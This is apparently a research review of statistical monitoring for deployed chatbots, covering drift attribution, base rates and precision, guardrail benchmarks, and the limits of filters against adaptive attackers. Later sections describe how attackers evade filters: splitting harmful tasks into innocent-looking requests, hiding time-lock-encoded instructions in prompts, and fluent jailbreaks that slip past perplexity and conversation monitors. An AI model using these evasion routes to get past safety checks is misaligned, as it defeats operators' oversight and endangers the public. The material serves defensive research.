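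A shared error budget gives the whole system a stated false-alarm rate, which separately calibrated filters lack. Shared data can also help the operator find the cause of an alarm.

### One flag rate, three causes

Suppose 90 percent of a chatbot's prompts are ordinary and 10 percent are risky, such as questions about drugs or hacking. A checker flags 1 percent of the outputs for ordinary prompts and 11 percent of those for risky ones. The overall flag rate is

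0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

One week the rate rises to 4 percent. Risky prompts may have grown to 30 percent of traffic:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%.

Or an update may have doubled both flag rates:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%.

A monitor that tracks only the flag rate raises the same alarm for a shift in prompts as for a silent update, but rolling back the update would help only in the second case. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of failures in AI systems, nevertheless puts both in a single class.

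To tell a change in traffic from a change in the model, the operator can store 1,000 prompts in the original mix and send them to the model again. A shift in live traffic can't affect the result because the stored mix is fixed. The checker should flag about 20 of the new outputs if only the traffic has changed, and about 40 if the model has.

However, the checker may have changed. If its vendor has made it stricter, so that it flags twice as many outputs of each kind, the live rate is again 4 percent and the replay again gives about 40 flags. The operator should therefore keep the outputs from the first run and score them again. Because those outputs are fixed, a different number of flags is evidence that the checker has changed.

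| What changed | Live flag rate | Flags after replaying 1,000 stored prompts | Flags after re-scoring 1,000 stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| Risky prompts grew to 30% | 4% | 20 | 20 |
| An update doubled both flag rates | 4% | 40 | 20 |
| The checker became stricter | 4% | 40 | 40 |

The stored prompts don't have to match the traffic, and a larger share of risky prompts can make the update easier to detect. With 900 ordinary prompts and 100 risky ones, the update adds about 20 flags, which is 2.7 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. With 500 of each, it adds about 60 flags, or 4.9 standard deviations. Re-scoring can be even more precise. If an unchanged checker always gives the same output the same score, even one different score shows that the checker has changed.

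Several causes can also act at once. If risky prompts grow to 30 percent and an update doubles both rates, the flag rate reaches 8 percent. Each change alone would have added 2 points, and their combination adds another 2, so the increase can't be divided uniquely between them. Replay can also miss an update that affects only kinds of prompt absent from the stored set. Running this week's prompts through the old model would cover those kinds, but a customer of a hosted model may no longer have access to it.

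The prompts may also depend on the model. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) points out that users adapt to the replies they get. If an update makes a chatbot refuse more often, people will rephrase their requests, and the share of risky prompts may rise. The operator would then find two changes with a single cause. Xie argues for one layer of sequential tests that follows whole interactions, but the article is a short discussion without experiments.

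*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a version of the re-scoring step. A language model judges a product's answers, and a betting monitor checks its scores for a decline. For every five live items, the judge also re-scores one of 200 stored answers that humans have scored, and a second betting monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. If the second monitor raises an alarm before the first does, or within 300 items afterwards, the verdict is that the judge has changed.

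When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in 57 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and in all 60 on summaries. On unchanged streams, it raised a false alarm in about 3 percent of runs, compared with 67 to 75 percent for an ordinary test repeated at every observation. But the stored set had to be large enough. In a simulated change of judge, with a set of 50 answers re-scored a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

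When the product and the judge had both changed, the method usually flagged only the judge. Li counts this as correct, but the operator would still have to find the fault in the product. Even when the method flags the product, the operator would need the replay to tell whether the prompts or the model changed. All the streams came from stored datasets rather than a live service.

### Weak signals and unfamiliar harms

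A filter that only compares each score with a threshold ignores the evidence in scores that don't reach it. Suppose an account sends ten prompts, each with a p-value of 0.04. A filter with a level of 1 percent lets them all through. A betting monitor that multiplies its wealth by 1/(2√p) gains a factor of 2.5 from each prompt, so its wealth passes 20 at the fourth prompt and reaches about 9,500 at the tenth. Multiplying these factors is valid only if each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, which is doubtful within a single conversation.

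An operator could attach such a monitor to one filter without combining the filters into a single framework. A framework can also pool weak evidence from different sources, such as slightly unusual prompts and slightly worse outputs, but the operator has to keep the separate results to find out what has changed.

Separate filters usually look for harms that someone has already listed. A test of whether traffic or outputs have changed can respond to an unlisted harm, if the harm affects what the test measures. T3 applies the same idea to individual requests by modeling safe prompts instead of harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 added little overhead when they built it into vLLM, a program for serving language models. But T3 worked less well when safe and harmful prompts looked alike, and a test on traffic needs many requests before it can raise an alarm, so neither can be relied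 on to stop the first case of a new harm.

### What separate filters do well

For a known harm, a dedicated filter is often the better tool. A filter for card numbers can block the first one that appears in a reply, and support staff can explain the decision in a sentence. A framework's alarm would be much harder to explain to a customer if the only reason given were that a monitor's wealth had reached 50. It becomes easier to explain once the operator has traced the cause, for example to a tripling of risky prompts.

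Separate filters are also easier to maintain. When an operator combines five filters into one calibrated score, an update to any of them can invalidate the calibration. If each vendor releases an update every two months, the operator has to recalibrate the combined score 30 times a year, and the whole system has no valid error rate until each recalibration is done. With separate thresholds, each update affects only one filter. Giving each filter its own reference data also limits the damage from contamination, since a contaminated reference set could distort the results of every test that shares it.

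An operator can keep most of these advantages within a framework by leaving the filters separate and sharing only the error budget, the logs and the stored prompts.

### Better scores or better thresholds?

A framework can't make up for filters that don't recognise harm. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that compares specialised guardrails with general-purpose language models. Each general model was given a simple instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The BELLS score is a weighted average of the share of direct harmful requests caught (a quarter), the share of jailbreaks caught (a quarter) and the share of benign prompts allowed (half), so a filter that blocks nothing scores 0.5.

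| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.82 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.81 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.70 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.65 |

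(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped. The order here matches its breakdown by type of harm.)

All six general models outscored all five specialised systems. The best of those five, NVIDIA's NeMo, works by prompting an older general model, GPT-3.5. Differences in threshold can't explain the whole gap. Raising Lakera Guard's threshold until it flagged only 1.5 percent of benign prompts could not have raised its detection rates, which were already below GPT-4's. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard flagged fewer benign prompts than GPT-4 did, so a lower threshold might have helped them, but the benchmark doesn't show by how much.

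GPT-4's false-alarm rate may look lower than it should because GPT-4 also helped to label the prompts, and people checked its labels only for the borderline and harmful ones. Mariaccia and colleagues did, however, keep a separate set for evaluating it. The jailbreak figures for some specialised systems may also overstate their performance. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an accompanying blog post, reports that some of these systems flagged everything written in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and the score excludes harmless prompts written in such templates. The tests took place in January and February 2025 and covered only single prompts.

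BELLS also gives a reason to keep a separate check, even when the check uses the same model as the chatbot. The general models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour was inconsistent with its classification on about 30 percent of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half.

Even a good score needs a calibrated threshold. A model that answers only "harmful" or "benign" still has a false-alarm rate, but its instructions set that rate indirectly. With the same instruction, GPT-4 flagged 1.5 percent of benign prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 11.5 percent. On 100,000 benign prompts a day, those rates would produce 1,500 and 11,500 false alarms.

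*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge model's instructions as the setting to choose, in place of a threshold. The simpler of its two methods generates 20 candidate instructions and tests each on labelled examples. It keeps those it can certify as missing no more than a chosen share of attacks, then selects the one that lets through the most benign inputs. Trying more candidates requires more data. Certifying a miss rate of at most 10 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 22 attacks for a single instruction that misses none of them, and 51 if that instruction is one of 20 candidates.

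They tested these methods on BIPIA, a collection of texts with hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini missed 60 percent of the attacks and GPT-5.4 mini missed 38 percent. With the limit on missed attacks set at 20 percent, their second method, which uses earlier results to write better instructions, cut these rates to 11 and 14 percent respectively. The best specialised classifier, PIGuard, missed 15 percent. Both calibrated models and PIGuard blocked about 15 percent of benign inputs. With calibration, the general models therefore performed about as well as a good specialised classifier. The certificate covers only missed attacks, and it no longer holds if the mix of attacks or the judge changes.

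Better scores also cost more. Asking a large model to check every request can roughly double the computing bill, whereas replaying 1,000 prompts a night adds only 1 percent to the model calls of a service with 100,000 requests a day. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes also counting retries, human review and the expected damage from failures. An expensive checker can then pay for itself. Suppose it adds $0.001 to each of 100,000 requests, or $100 a day, and halves the flag rate from 2 to 1 percent by removing false alarms. If each flag takes $1 of staff time, the operator saves $1,000 a day in staff time. *RADE* sets fixed limits on harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as the disclosure of sensitive data.

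### Proposals for monitoring after deployment

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for formal tests of deployed medical AI in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that occasional manual checks often find a decline in performance only after it has harmed patients, and that averages can hide a decline in one group. Tests with stated error rates would give hospitals and regulators a reproducible procedure.

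They propose separate tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. The null hypothesis of the first is that the data have the same distribution as before deployment. The null hypothesis of the second is

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after deployment and τ is the largest acceptable drop. If the first test finds a change, the hospital runs the second and then looks for the patients affected. When the first test uses only patients' characteristics, this order saves the expense of confirming diagnoses, but the hospital will never investigate a failure that the first test misses.

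Dolin and colleagues reject conformal monitoring partly because the exchangeability it assumes is easily violated in hospitals. Their own tests make a stronger assumption, that the data within each period are independent draws from one distribution, so the same objection applies. They exclude language models from their proposal and describe finding the cause of a drift as an open problem. That problem is partly easier for chatbots because an operator can replay last year's prompts, whereas a hospital can't rerun last year's patients to see whether the link between symptoms and disease has changed.

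Two proposals from 2026 apply similar ideas to language models. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) suggest running a task many times before deployment, storing the distribution of answers, and measuring how far later answers move from it. They tested this with one model on two small tasks, classifying one borrower's risk and naming the best music album, with 50 or 100 runs per condition. They varied the prompt and the temperature but not the model, so the results don't show whether the method would detect a model update.

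In the album task, a change in the leading answer's share counted as real if it exceeded 6 percentage points. With 50 runs per condition and a share of 88 percent, chance alone would produce such a change in more than a quarter of comparisons. In the borrower task, the results depended heavily on the checker. Some replies named the wrong risk category first and then corrected it. For one prompt, every reply counted as correct when the checker scored the whole text, but not when it scored only the first category named.

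In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a gate that blocks an update until it passes tests for each kind of risk. In their example, generated database code must pass more than 95 percent of its tests, and every structured output must have the right format. They tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts in three categories and three to five runs of each prompt. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a test the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced update, though random variation could also explain it.

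They acknowledge choosing their thresholds by intuition. Five runs of each of about eight prompts give roughly 40 results per category. Even if the runs were independent, a model that passed only 95 percent of the time would have a 13 percent chance of passing every run. A gate that requires every run to pass would also reject an unchanged model with a 1 percent failure rate about a third of the time.

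### What has been tried in live use

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported an evaluation in live production. The evidence on generative AI was mostly vendors' claims. Software usually detected problems and sent alerts, while people did much of the work of finding causes.

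No published system appears to test prompts, updates and outputs together in live deployment, with or without a shared error rate, though companies may run such systems without publishing them. The review divides a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the outputs, and no source monitored all five. This doesn't quite settle whether anyone tests prompts, updates and outputs together, because all three belong mainly to one layer, the path from input to output.

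Some parts of the framework have run in deployment, such as Leshin and colleagues' monitor of commercial endpoints, which tests only the model. Nobody seems to have published how often a full set of these tests raises false alarms on real traffic or identifies the right cause.

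## How rare can misuse be before detection stops working?

Suppose 100 of a million requests are misuse, and a filter catches 90 percent of misuse with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The filter flags 90 of the 100 misuse requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. If a reviewer spends a minute on each flag, finding the 90 takes about 168 hours.

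This happens even if nobody tries to evade the filter. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common misuse is as well as on the filter. Bayes' rule puts this most simply in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

Before a flag, the odds that a request is misuse are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.01 = 90, which gives 1 to 111. For half of this filter's flags to be correct, misuse would have to make up about 1.1 percent of requests. If misuse stays at 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent without lowering the detection rate.

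### How rare is it in practice?

Companies publish little about how common misuse is, but OpenAI has published figures for other rare kinds of messages. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05 percent contain signs of suicidal thoughts. These users need help and aren't misusing the model, but the detection problem is the same. ChatGPT handles about 18 billion messages a week, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs*, so 0.01 percent is about 1.8 million messages. The filter above would find about 1.6 million of them and wrongly flag about 180 million others.

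Judging users instead of messages makes the target more common, since 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the filter then has many chances to raise a false alarm about each user. Gizmodo's figures imply about 22 messages per user per week. If everyone sent that many and false alarms were independent, a false alarm rate of 1 percent per message would flag about one in five harmless users every week.

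Enforcement counts are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Neither count is a misuse rate, because one person can open many accounts, and the later count also includes bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported regions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in December 2025, Anthropic's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05 percent of live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier system. That is 500 flags per million requests. If misuse of this kind were as common as 1 in 10,000, a million requests would contain 100 cases, so at most 100 of the 500 flags would be correct.

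An operator can't easily estimate prevalence by subtracting the expected false alarms from the flags. If the first filter's false-alarm rate is 1.01 percent instead of the assumed 1 percent, it produces 100 extra flags per million requests, more than all the misuse it catches.

### Adding a second stage

The operator can send flagged requests to a second filter and act only if both filters flag them. If the second filter has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it flags 81 of the 90 misuses and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so precision rises from 0.9 to 45 percent. A third such filter would leave 73 misuses and one false alarm.

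Filters often raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. If two filters each flag 1 percent of harmless requests and the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, both flag a fraction 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ of those requests. The table also uses ρ as the correlation between their detections.

| Correlation | Misuses both filters flag | Harmless requests both filters flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
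| 0 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 1,090 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 5,049 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 means that the second filter confirms 11 percent of the first filter's false alarms instead of 1 percent. The operator should therefore measure the second filter's false-alarm rate on harmless requests that the first has flagged. Collecting 1,000 of these flagged requests takes about 100,000 harmless requests.

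Anthropic's filter has two stages. A probe on the model's activations escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and a second stage averaged the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. Since the whole system flagged only 0.05 percent of traffic, the second stage cleared about 99 percent of what it received. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. This is good evidence that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, but it doesn't show how often they raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

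### Why test results look better

Many benchmarks contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. On such a benchmark, the filter from the first example would have a precision of 99 percent. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial safety API, also calculates precision for assumed misuse rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. Even the lowest of these is higher than the actual rate on many services. At 1 percent, the example filter's precision would be 48 percent, over 50 times its precision at a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000.

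The audit uses the pessimistic ends of its confidence intervals for these calculations. Otherwise, a detector that raised no false alarms in testing would appear to have perfect precision no matter how rare misuse was. With 300 harmless test prompts and no false alarms, the 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate still has an upper end of about 1.3 percent.

F1, like AUROC, can hide large differences at low false-alarm rates. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a safety classifier with an F1 score of 88.8 percent on harmful requests, barely above DeepSeek's 88.5 percent. But with each model's threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6 percent. On requests about chemical weapons, the classifier caught only 61.1 percent. A 5 percent false-alarm rate is far too high for rare misuse, since in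 the million requests above, the classifier would raise about 50,000 false alarms and correctly flag 79 requests.

### Requests that look innocuous

Detection is harder still for covert misuse, where someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on such requests and measured an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After training on a fifth of the prompts, it reached 0.76 on the split requests and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. The harmless prompts in this test covered technical subjects similar to those of the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would be easier to tell apart from misuse. The figures are rough because the main set of harmful tasks contained only 50 questions.

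Brown and colleagues then measured precision on the split requests at a threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful ones.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision | Precision if every prompt were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The first row implies that the detector flagged about 54 percent of harmless prompts. (The paper lists a false-positive rate of 84.4 percent there, but that number is the share of flags that were wrong.)

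In another test, a language model read up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and decided whether the user was harmful. With Llama 3 70B, this raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Precision at 90 percent detection stayed between 13 and 19 percent, even when only 1 in 4,000 of a harmful user's prompts was harmful.

That last result is suspiciously good. The simulated users had at most 400 earlier prompts, so at a rate of 1 in 4,000, about 90 percent or more of the harmful users would have sent no harmful prompts. A monitor would have to flag nearly everyone to catch 90 percent of them, so its precision may just reflect the share of harmful users in the test.

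### How dilution weakens a batch test

The amount of traffic a batch test needs depends on how diluted the misuse is.

Suppose harmless requests have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and hostile requests score d higher on average. If a fraction e of the traffic is hostile, the average score rises by ed. The average of n independent harmless scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the rise is worth ed√n standard deviations. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.645 standard deviations above normal. For 80 percent power, the expected rise has to exceed that by another 0.842, for a total of 2.487. Setting ed√n equal to 2.487 gives

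n = (2.487 / ed)² ≈ 6.18 / (ed)².

With d = 2, the test needs about 15,500 requests if 1 percent are hostile and about 1.5 million if 0.1 percent are. Misuse that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much traffic to detect. The number of hostile requests in that traffic also rises, from about 155 to about 1,500, so rarer misuse can do more damage before the alarm. If 1 in 10,000 requests is hostile, the test needs 155 million requests, or five months of traffic for a service that handles a million a day.

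These figures apply when the operator knows the normal average. If the operator has to estimate it from a reference sample the same size as the batch, both samples must be twice as large.

A better detector greatly reduces the number of requests needed, because d is squared too. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, d = 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC of 0.60 for split requests corresponds to a d of about 0.36, and the 0.76 after training corresponds to a d of about 1. If 1 percent of traffic is hostile, training would therefore cut the number of requests needed from about 480,000 to 62,000.

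MMD tests follow the same law. Diluting misuse to a fraction e of queries multiplies MMD² by e², as in the audits of partial substitution, while chance variation in its estimate shrinks as 1/n, so the required window grows as 1/e². Liu and colleagues' detector flagged 59 percent of windows of 1,500 queries when 5 percent were attacks. By this law, the same detection rate would require windows of about 37,500 queries at 1 percent and 3.75 million at 0.1 percent. The largest window contains about 7 trillion pairs of queries to compare.

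More data stops helping once the rise in the average expected from misuse is smaller than the average's ordinary drift. With d = 2 and 0.1 percent of traffic hostile, the average rises by only 0.002 standard deviations. If it normally moves by 0.01 standard deviations between weekdays and weekends, a test with millions of requests will mostly detect that difference instead of misuse.

### Counting extreme scores

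Averaging weights all scores equally, but a few hostile requests are easiest to notice among the highest scores. The operator can instead count the scores above a high threshold and test whether there are more than expected. The table below compares the two approaches for bell-shaped scores, again at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power.

| Hostile share | d | Requests needed to test the average | Requests needed to count high scores |
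|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 15,500 | 5,000 (above 3) |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.5 million | 350,000 (above 3) |
| 0.1% | 4 | 386,000 | 5,600 (above 4) |

In the last row, the batch contains only about six hostile requests, but harmless requests so rarely score above 4 that two such scores are enough to trigger an alarm. Counting does better when hostile requests are rare but score far above the rest. At d = 1 the two approaches need about the same amount of data, and at d = 0.5 counting needs over 40 percent more data.

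The best threshold depends on d, which the operator usually doesn't know. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, review a method that tries many thresholds. They trace it to John Tukey's story of a young scientist who ran 250 tests and was delighted that 11 were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at every level a:

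HC(a) = √N (F(a) − a) / √(a(1 − a)),

where N is the number of requests and F(a) is the share of them with a p-value of a or less. The test statistic is the largest HC(a) over a chosen range of levels, and simulations without attacks supply its alarm threshold.

In one simulation, Donoho and Jin generated samples of a million scores, with 0.1 percent of the scores drawn from a distribution with d = 2. Higher criticism separated these samples well from samples with no such scores. A test of the average score at the 5 percent level would detect the difference only 64 percent of the time.

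There is also a limit for every possible test. Write the hostile share as N^(−b). When b is between 1/2 and 1, the share is too small to move the average detectably, and in very large samples no test works reliably unless d exceeds √(2r ln N), where

r = b − 1/2 if b ≤ 3/4, and r = (1 − √(1 − b))² if b > 3/4.

For a million requests, this gives a minimum d of about 2.1 if 100 are hostile and 3.1 if 10 are. As the sample grows, higher criticism works wherever the best test does. Safety scores are rarely bell-shaped, but *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends both the limit and higher criticism's optimality to a broad class of other distributions.

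A real sample needs a larger d than this minimum. If d = 3 in the earlier example of a million requests with 100 misuses, the operator expects about 32 harmless scores above 4, and the misuses add about 16. A test on the total count has about 80 percent power. The operator can be fairly confident that something is wrong, although two thirds of the high-scoring requests are still harmless.

This only works if the operator knows how often harmless requests score above 4. Estimating a rate of 32 per million to within about 10 percent takes roughly 3 million harmless requests, and a slight change in the mix of users could raise that rate by half. Related requests can also have correlated scores, and Donoho and Jin cite work showing that higher criticism can perform poorly when the correlation is strong.

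### Searching in many dimensions

A filter's score is a single number that should rise with misuse, so the operator knows which direction to check. A test on embeddings may have to look for a change in any of a thousand directions, and random differences across them can hide a real change.

Suppose an embedding has 1,024 independent dimensions, each with standard deviation 1, and hostile requests differ from normal ones by 2 in one unknown direction. If 1 percent of the traffic is hostile, a test based on the squared distance between the batch's average and the normal average needs about 295,000 requests, compared with 15,500 when the direction is known. For tests of this kind, the required sample size grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. Real embeddings have correlated dimensions, so not knowing the direction usually increases the required sample size by less than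 in this example.

MMD with common kernels has a similar weakness. The error in an estimate of MMD² doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, but MMD² itself can shrink until it is smaller than the error. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) attributes the belief that MMD lacks this weakness partly to a theorem about estimation.

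Earlier simulations also gave conflicting results because researchers made the problem harder in different ways as they added dimensions. If the two distributions differ by 1 in every dimension, each new dimension adds evidence and power falls only slowly, but if they differ in just one dimension, the new dimensions add only noise. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the total information about the difference constant, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With it held constant, power fell as dimensions increased for every kernel width they tried. Their evidence came mostly from simulations, and they left a complete proof to later work.

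The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of difference being tested for. Yan and Zhang (2022) show in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* that the sample size relative to the number of dimensions determines which moments of a distribution (such as its mean or variance) a kernel test can compare. A batch large enough to reveal a change in the average embedding may therefore be too small to reveal a subtler change in the shape of the distribution. Compressing the embeddings to fewer dimensions reduces the data needed, as long as the compression keeps the directions in which hostile requests differ from ordinary ones.

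## Can detection hold against people who adapt to it?

The calculations above assumed that d, the gap between the scores of hostile and harmless requests, is fixed. An attacker who learns which wordings score lower can shrink that gap. In a test on the average score, halving d quadruples the traffic the operator needs, and if d reaches zero, no amount of traffic is enough. The false-alarm rate stays the same because it depends only on harmless requests.

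### What an attacker can and can't change

Conformal calibration doesn't use attackers' prompts, so its limit on false alarms holds whatever they send, unless they contaminate the calibration set. Power, the share of attacks the filter catches, depends on which attacks they choose to send, and they often choose after seeing what the filter blocks. Suppose a filter with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent catches 90 percent of a large collection of known attacks. If someone finds an attack among the other 10 percent and all attackers switch to it, the detection rate falls to zero, while the filter still blocks 1 percent of benign prompts.

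A simple inequality limits every test. Let δ be the total variation distance between benign prompts and attacks, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. The prompts that a filter blocks are one such set, so

power ≤ false-alarm rate + δ.

If δ is 0.2 and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, no filter can catch more than 21 percent of attacks. Attackers can't always make δ small, because their prompts must still obtain something harmful. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection of unfamiliar data is impossible when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, but gives methods that work when a minimum distance separates them. Harmful and ordinary chatbot traffic will always overlap somewhat, since a poisoner and a toxicology student can send the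 same question.

Even when attacks differ from ordinary traffic, no test can look for every kind of difference equally well. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that any test has high power against only a limited set of changes, which the choice of test fixes in advance. Against most others, its power is close to its false-alarm rate. Take an embedding with 1,024 independent dimensions, and suppose an attack moves a batch's average by K standard errors along one of them. If βᵢ is the power against a move along dimension i, then any test with a false-alarm rate of α satisfies

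(β₁ − α)² + … + (β₁₀₂₄ − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

With α at 5 percent and K at 2, the right-hand side is about 2.5. A test designed for a single dimension can have 64 percent power in that dimension. But no test can reach 50 percent power in more than 12 dimensions, and every test has at most 10 percent power in its weakest dimension, which an attacker who knows the test can choose. Quadrupling the traffic doubles K and makes the bound too loose to be useful, but the attacker can undo this by halving the share of hostile requests.

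### A theorem about fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a different kind of limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. A filter may not have enough computing time to tell hostile prompts from benign ones, even if the two differ.

They assume that benign prompts are varied and that the filter lets nearly all of them through. The filter runs much faster than the model and can't use the model's weights. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computing time to open, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several, whose security depends on certain mathematical problems being as hard as they seem.

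Under these assumptions, for any source of benign prompts there are a model and a source of hostile prompts such that the hostile prompts make the model produce harmful output and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the benign ones. The power of any such filter is therefore almost no higher than its false-alarm rate.

The proof uses hostile prompts that look ordinary but contain an encoded instruction. The model has enough time to decode the instruction and follow it. The filter has to decide sooner, and without decoding the instruction it can't detect that one is there. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) conclude that any such filter that flags the hostile prompts also flags the benign ones.

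The theorem establishes only that some models defeat every fast filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as holding for "any filter-based alignment system". Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, since it searches its prompts for locked instructions and follows them. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the result doesn't cover attacks on a fixed, honestly trained model.

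Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses can become real ones. In 2016, thieves used a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal over $60 million. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, adds that an outside body that imposes a filter needs it to work for any model, and concludes that auditors should have access to a model's weights. The argument is strong for a regulator who doesn't trust the developer, but it matters less to a developer who filters prompts for its own model. Still, the gap in computing power is also a practical weakness. Quanta Magazine describes a related attack, published in October 2025, that got past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

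The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that is as slow as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, because the operator could use it in place of the untrusted model, and that it would be no easier to align. But the BELLS results suggest that a second copy of the same model can add protection, because general models that were asked to judge requests often recognised harm in ones they would have answered. Running the second copy takes about twice the computation. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem that cover much slower filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker by holding a secret key.

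Another of their theorems covers filters that check the model's answers, even filters slower than the model. It applies only when the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. It therefore doesn't apply to a filter that looks for card numbers, which are easy to recognise.

### Defences whose assumptions fail

A defence can also fail against attackers who know nothing about it. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that were not tailored to any of the defences. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 13.3 percent of the time without a defence and 10.7 to 16.0 percent of the time with one, depending on which of five defences was used. One of the five, a perplexity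 filter, raised no alarm in 3,000 trials, 346 of which ended in a jailbreak.

The auditors built the sixth defence, a monitor for whole conversations, around a CUSUM chart. This chart is close to the best possible detector if harm scores tend to fall in ordinary conversations and rise once an attack begins. In the audit, the individual turns of an attack looked harmless, so the scores didn't rise and the chart accumulated almost nothing.

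| Outcome of conversation | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| No jailbreak | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| All | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

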